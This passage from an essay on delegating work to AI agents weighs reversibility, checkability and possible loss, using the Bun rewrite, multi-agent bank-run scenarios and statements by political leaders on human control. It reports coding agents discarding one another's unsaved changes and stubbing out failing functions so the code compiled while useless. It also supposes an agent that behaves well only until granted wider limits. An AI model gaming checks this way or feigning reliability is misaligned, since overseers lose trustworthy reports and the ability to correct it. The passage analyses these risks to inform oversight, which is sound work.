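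Users can give an agent more autonomy without paying less attention to it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong. The longest sessions ran for over 40 minutes without interruption. This kind of supervision works if the user can see a mistake in time to stop it, which is more likely with an hour of coding than with a bank transfer.

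These figures describe one company's coding tool, and programmers may be unusually willing to let an agent work alone. But according to a third Anthropic study, of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, the share of GitHub projects with signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025.

One reason to delegate broadly is higher output. At businesses that had adopted auto mode, programmers who used it submitted about 25% more code changes than those who didn't. The most active programmers may have been the first to start using it, but even a much smaller real gain would be hard for a competitor to ignore.

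Competition changes the inequality by raising b. Suppose broad delegation saves a company $1,000 per task, and the company would lose another $4,000 of business per task if only its rival delegated broadly. The company's b rises from $1,000 to $5,000, so it will accept five times the risk. Society gains nothing from the extra $4,000, which only moves from one company to the other. A rule that bound both companies would remove the $4,000 incentive without taking away the $1,000 saving.

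People also can't divide every problem into small, separately approved pieces. A negotiator who has to refer every sentence back to a client will rarely reach a good agreement, because each concession depends on the ones before it. A research programme is similar if each result changes which experiment should come next. People who judge each step of such work in isolation may reject a sensible first step whose purpose becomes clear only later, or accept a series of steps that makes no sense as a whole.

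### A bounded task can be very large

Agents can have broad discretion over their methods even when the job is strictly limited. One of the largest pieces of work that agents completed in 2026 was a bounded task. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using agents to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. About 64 copies of Claude, working at once under one engineer, finished in 11 days at a cost of around $165,000. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, estimated that three engineers would have needed a year.

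The job would be finished when the new program behaved like the old one and passed Bun's whole test suite on six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. The suite made almost 1.4 million checks on one platform alone. The tests were already written in a third language, so they worked on either version without changes.

Sumner did the translation all at once, because doing it piece by piece would have required a lot of temporary code to connect the two halves. So the project as a whole was also better left undivided, but each agent within it had a small role. One wrote the code for a file, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

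The agents still made mistakes similar to earlier examples. Two minutes into the full run, they began disrupting each other's work with commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. When he asked them to get the program to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which satisfied the literal request but left the program useless. He told the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and the later tests would have exposed any that remained. He had the operating system enforce limits on tests that could exhaust the machine's memory or processors, because he wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'". The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

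The finished program had 19 known new faults, all of which the team has since fixed. One came from a line that did necessary work inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from the version users receive, so the feature worked for developers but failed for some users. Even an excellent test suite misses some faults, but the old version still existed, and the team kept the new one out of its numbered releases while it looked for more faults.

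Software work is unusually easy to check. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that programs can check most software results automatically and that errors appear quickly. But checking legal work takes a qualified lawyer. There is no correct answer to compare a long-term plan with, and an early error in one affects every later step.

Running a company is much harder to bound than translating a program. Kolt discusses an instruction to "make $1 million on a retail web platform" within a few months, starting from $100,000. The instruction sets a deadline and a result that anyone can check on a bank statement, but it leaves open which goods the agent may sell, to whom, and by what methods. The bank statement would not show whether the agent had misled customers to make its profit.

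A task therefore needs both a fixed end and a check that covers most of what people care about. Bun's tests come close, since people mainly want such a tool to do what it did before, without crashing. A bank balance covers very little of what matters about a business. A public policy is even harder to check, because its effects take years to appear, people disagree about which effects matter, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

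### When small effects add up

Limits on each agent can also fail when there are many agents. Suppose a bank has a million customers, each with an agent that is allowed to move their savings somewhere safer. The bank will fail if 200,000 customers leave in one day. A rumour starts, and every agent transfers its customer's money. Each transfer is small and within the agent's authority. Under an inaction baseline, each agent compares the result with a world where it did nothing and the other 999,999 still acted. The bank fails in that world too, so the agent's measured impact is a single transfer.

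This is the problem of the two AIs that each looked harmless because of the other, but on a larger scale and without any plan to avoid a penalty. A higher λ would help only if it were high enough to stop ordinary transfers as well.

Impact budgets add up in a similar way. If each of a million agents has a budget of 0.0001, together they can have an impact of 100, more than twice that of the catastrophic plan in the four-plan example. To keep the total below 10, whoever sets the budgets would have to give each agent less than 0.00001, which may be too little for useful work. They would also have to know how many agents there were.

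Whether anyone can set a limit on the agents' total effects depends on who runs them. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. If one organisation controls all the agents, it can add up their effects and stop them together. Several organisations may instead share a platform with common rules, where each controls only its own agents. On the open internet, no one is in charge, and the agents' combined behaviour can cause a failure that no single organisation can correct.

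Kolt warns, for example, that agents belonging to competing shops might learn to keep prices high, even though each would only be setting its own shop's prices, as instructed. Limits on individual agents would miss this, but someone who can see the whole market might notice it. In the banking example, the bank could slow withdrawals once they passed a certain total, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. This limit applies to the customers' combined withdrawals, and it works whether they use agents or act for themselves.

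A gradual accumulation has no such meeting point. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, because the systems behind them will have become too complicated. This resembles Christiano's gradual catastrophe, and bounded tasks could cause it. A thousand companies may each have good reasons to let an agent handle one more decision, although none of them would choose the final result.

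### Where developers and governments draw the line

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, distinguished between an AI that governs society, which he rejected, and an AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He was responding to a November 2026 Axios report that some people at Anthropic thought sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over decisions that humans now make. Amodei said people should not surrender their free will to AI, and Axios stood by its report.

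Amodei's distinction resembles the one between a bounded and a broadly delegated agent. It is useful for a single assignment, but its meaning is less clear for many assignments together. An agent that decides on one loan is completing a task, but if agents decided on nearly all loans, they would in effect determine who could buy a house, even though nobody had asked them to govern anything.

Amodei would also slow or stop automation that threatened severe job losses, or that let AI develop the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision. The second case shows that the type of work does not settle how far to delegate it. Translating Bun and building a new AI model both involve writing software, but the new model could cause far greater losses. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", so the two rivals seem to agree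 on this point. Amodei complained that some competitors talked about human control without changing what they built.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (British Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham called on nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Its first guardrail is that AI does what people want and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The other three concern openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

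How much this would restrict delegation depends on what counts as control. If a person only has to approve each action, Anthropic's testers were in control when they let through 86% of the dangerous commands. The first guardrail is stricter, since people must notice the problem and still have time to act. Under that standard, a company could let an agent translate a program for 11 days, but might not be allowed to let one trade shares too fast for anyone to intervene. The standard is demanding for powerful systems. Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

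If safety methods that work today may fail on more powerful AI, a low Δp may hold only for the current model. A company that has good reason to trust an agent with a job may lose that reason when it installs a more capable model, even if the job stays the same.

Kolt draws on legal principles that already apply to delegated authority. A human agent must stay within the authority the principal gave, interpret unclear instructions according to what the principal would reasonably want, and in some circumstances ask the principal. An agent can normally appoint a subagent only if the principal seems to consent, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. A general duty of loyalty covers the many situations the instructions don't mention.

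These rules would settle some questions that a list of permissions leaves open, such as whether Armstrong's robot may build a helper. But Kolt doubts that the usual ways of enforcing them will work on AI. A fine deters people because they want to keep their money, which an AI agent may not care about. An agent may also cause harm through incompetence at an unfamiliar task, which stronger incentives would not fix. Monitoring is expensive, and it is hardest when the agent works very fast or has skills that its user lacks. The law is probably more useful for deciding what an agent may do, and who is liable if it does something else, than for keeping the agent within those limits.

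### Matching the assignment to the risk

Three properties of an assignment matter most: whether people can undo its effects, whether they can check its results, and how large the loss could be. The first two matter largely because they affect the third. If an agent does damage at a steady rate, then roughly

possible loss = damage per day × days until someone stops it + the cost of what nobody can undo

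Suppose an agent that sets prices makes a mistake that costs $2,000 a day. Weekly checks limit the loss to about $14,000, and monthly checks limit it to about $60,000. Frequent checks hardly help with an agent that publishes confidential records, because most of the harm can't be undone once the records are public.

The table applies this to several assignments. The entries are judgements, and the details of a particular job could change them.

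| Assignment | Can people undo it? | Can people check it? | Possible loss | Suitable delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort email into an archive | Yes | Easily | Small | Broad, without permission to delete |
| Translate a program in a separate copy | Yes | Mostly, with tests | Small until release | Broad, but a person decides on release |
| Pay refunds of up to $100 | Sometimes | By sampling | The daily limit | Broad below the limit |
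| Run an online shop | Partly | Profit easily, conduct poorly | The budget, plus harm to customers | In stages, with regular checks |
| Design a drug | Yes, until someone takes it | Slowly, in trials | Large once in use | Broad for the design, while people decide on each trial |
| Operate a power grid | Not the harm from a blackout | Often too late | Very large | Narrow, within limits that other equipment enforces |
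| Set national tax policy | Slowly | Poorly | Very large | Advice only |
| Develop a more capable AI | Perhaps not | Poorly | No known ceiling | Narrow, with people supervising each stage |

In several of these jobs, mistakes do little harm until a certain point, such as the program's release or the drug's first dose. An agent can have wide freedom up to that point, with careful human review of the result. Reviewers then make a few important decisions, which people seem to handle better than hundreds of small requests. This doesn't work for the power grid, where nearly every action takes effect immediately, so the limits have to be in place beforehand.

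An agent that only recommends a tax policy can still mislead the people who choose the policy, particularly if they approve its recommendations as readily as programmers approve an agent's commands.

For jobs in the middle of the table, people can widen the delegation gradually and use the testing calculation to estimate how fast. After n tasks without a serious failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, so an extra benefit of b per task justifies a possible loss of up to about b·n/3. If b is $1,000, 30 such tasks justify a possible loss of $10,000, and 3,000 justify $1 million. An online shop could raise its agent's spending limit on this basis. A possible loss of $10 billion would still require the 30 million tasks calculated earlier.

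An agent's track record is evidence of reliability only if people would have noticed a failure, and only for similar work. Relying on it also assumes that the agent will behave the same way when the stakes rise, which would be false of an agent that was behaving well only until it got a higher limit. After a change of model, the record should start again near zero, and the limits should return to a level at which the company could absorb the loss.
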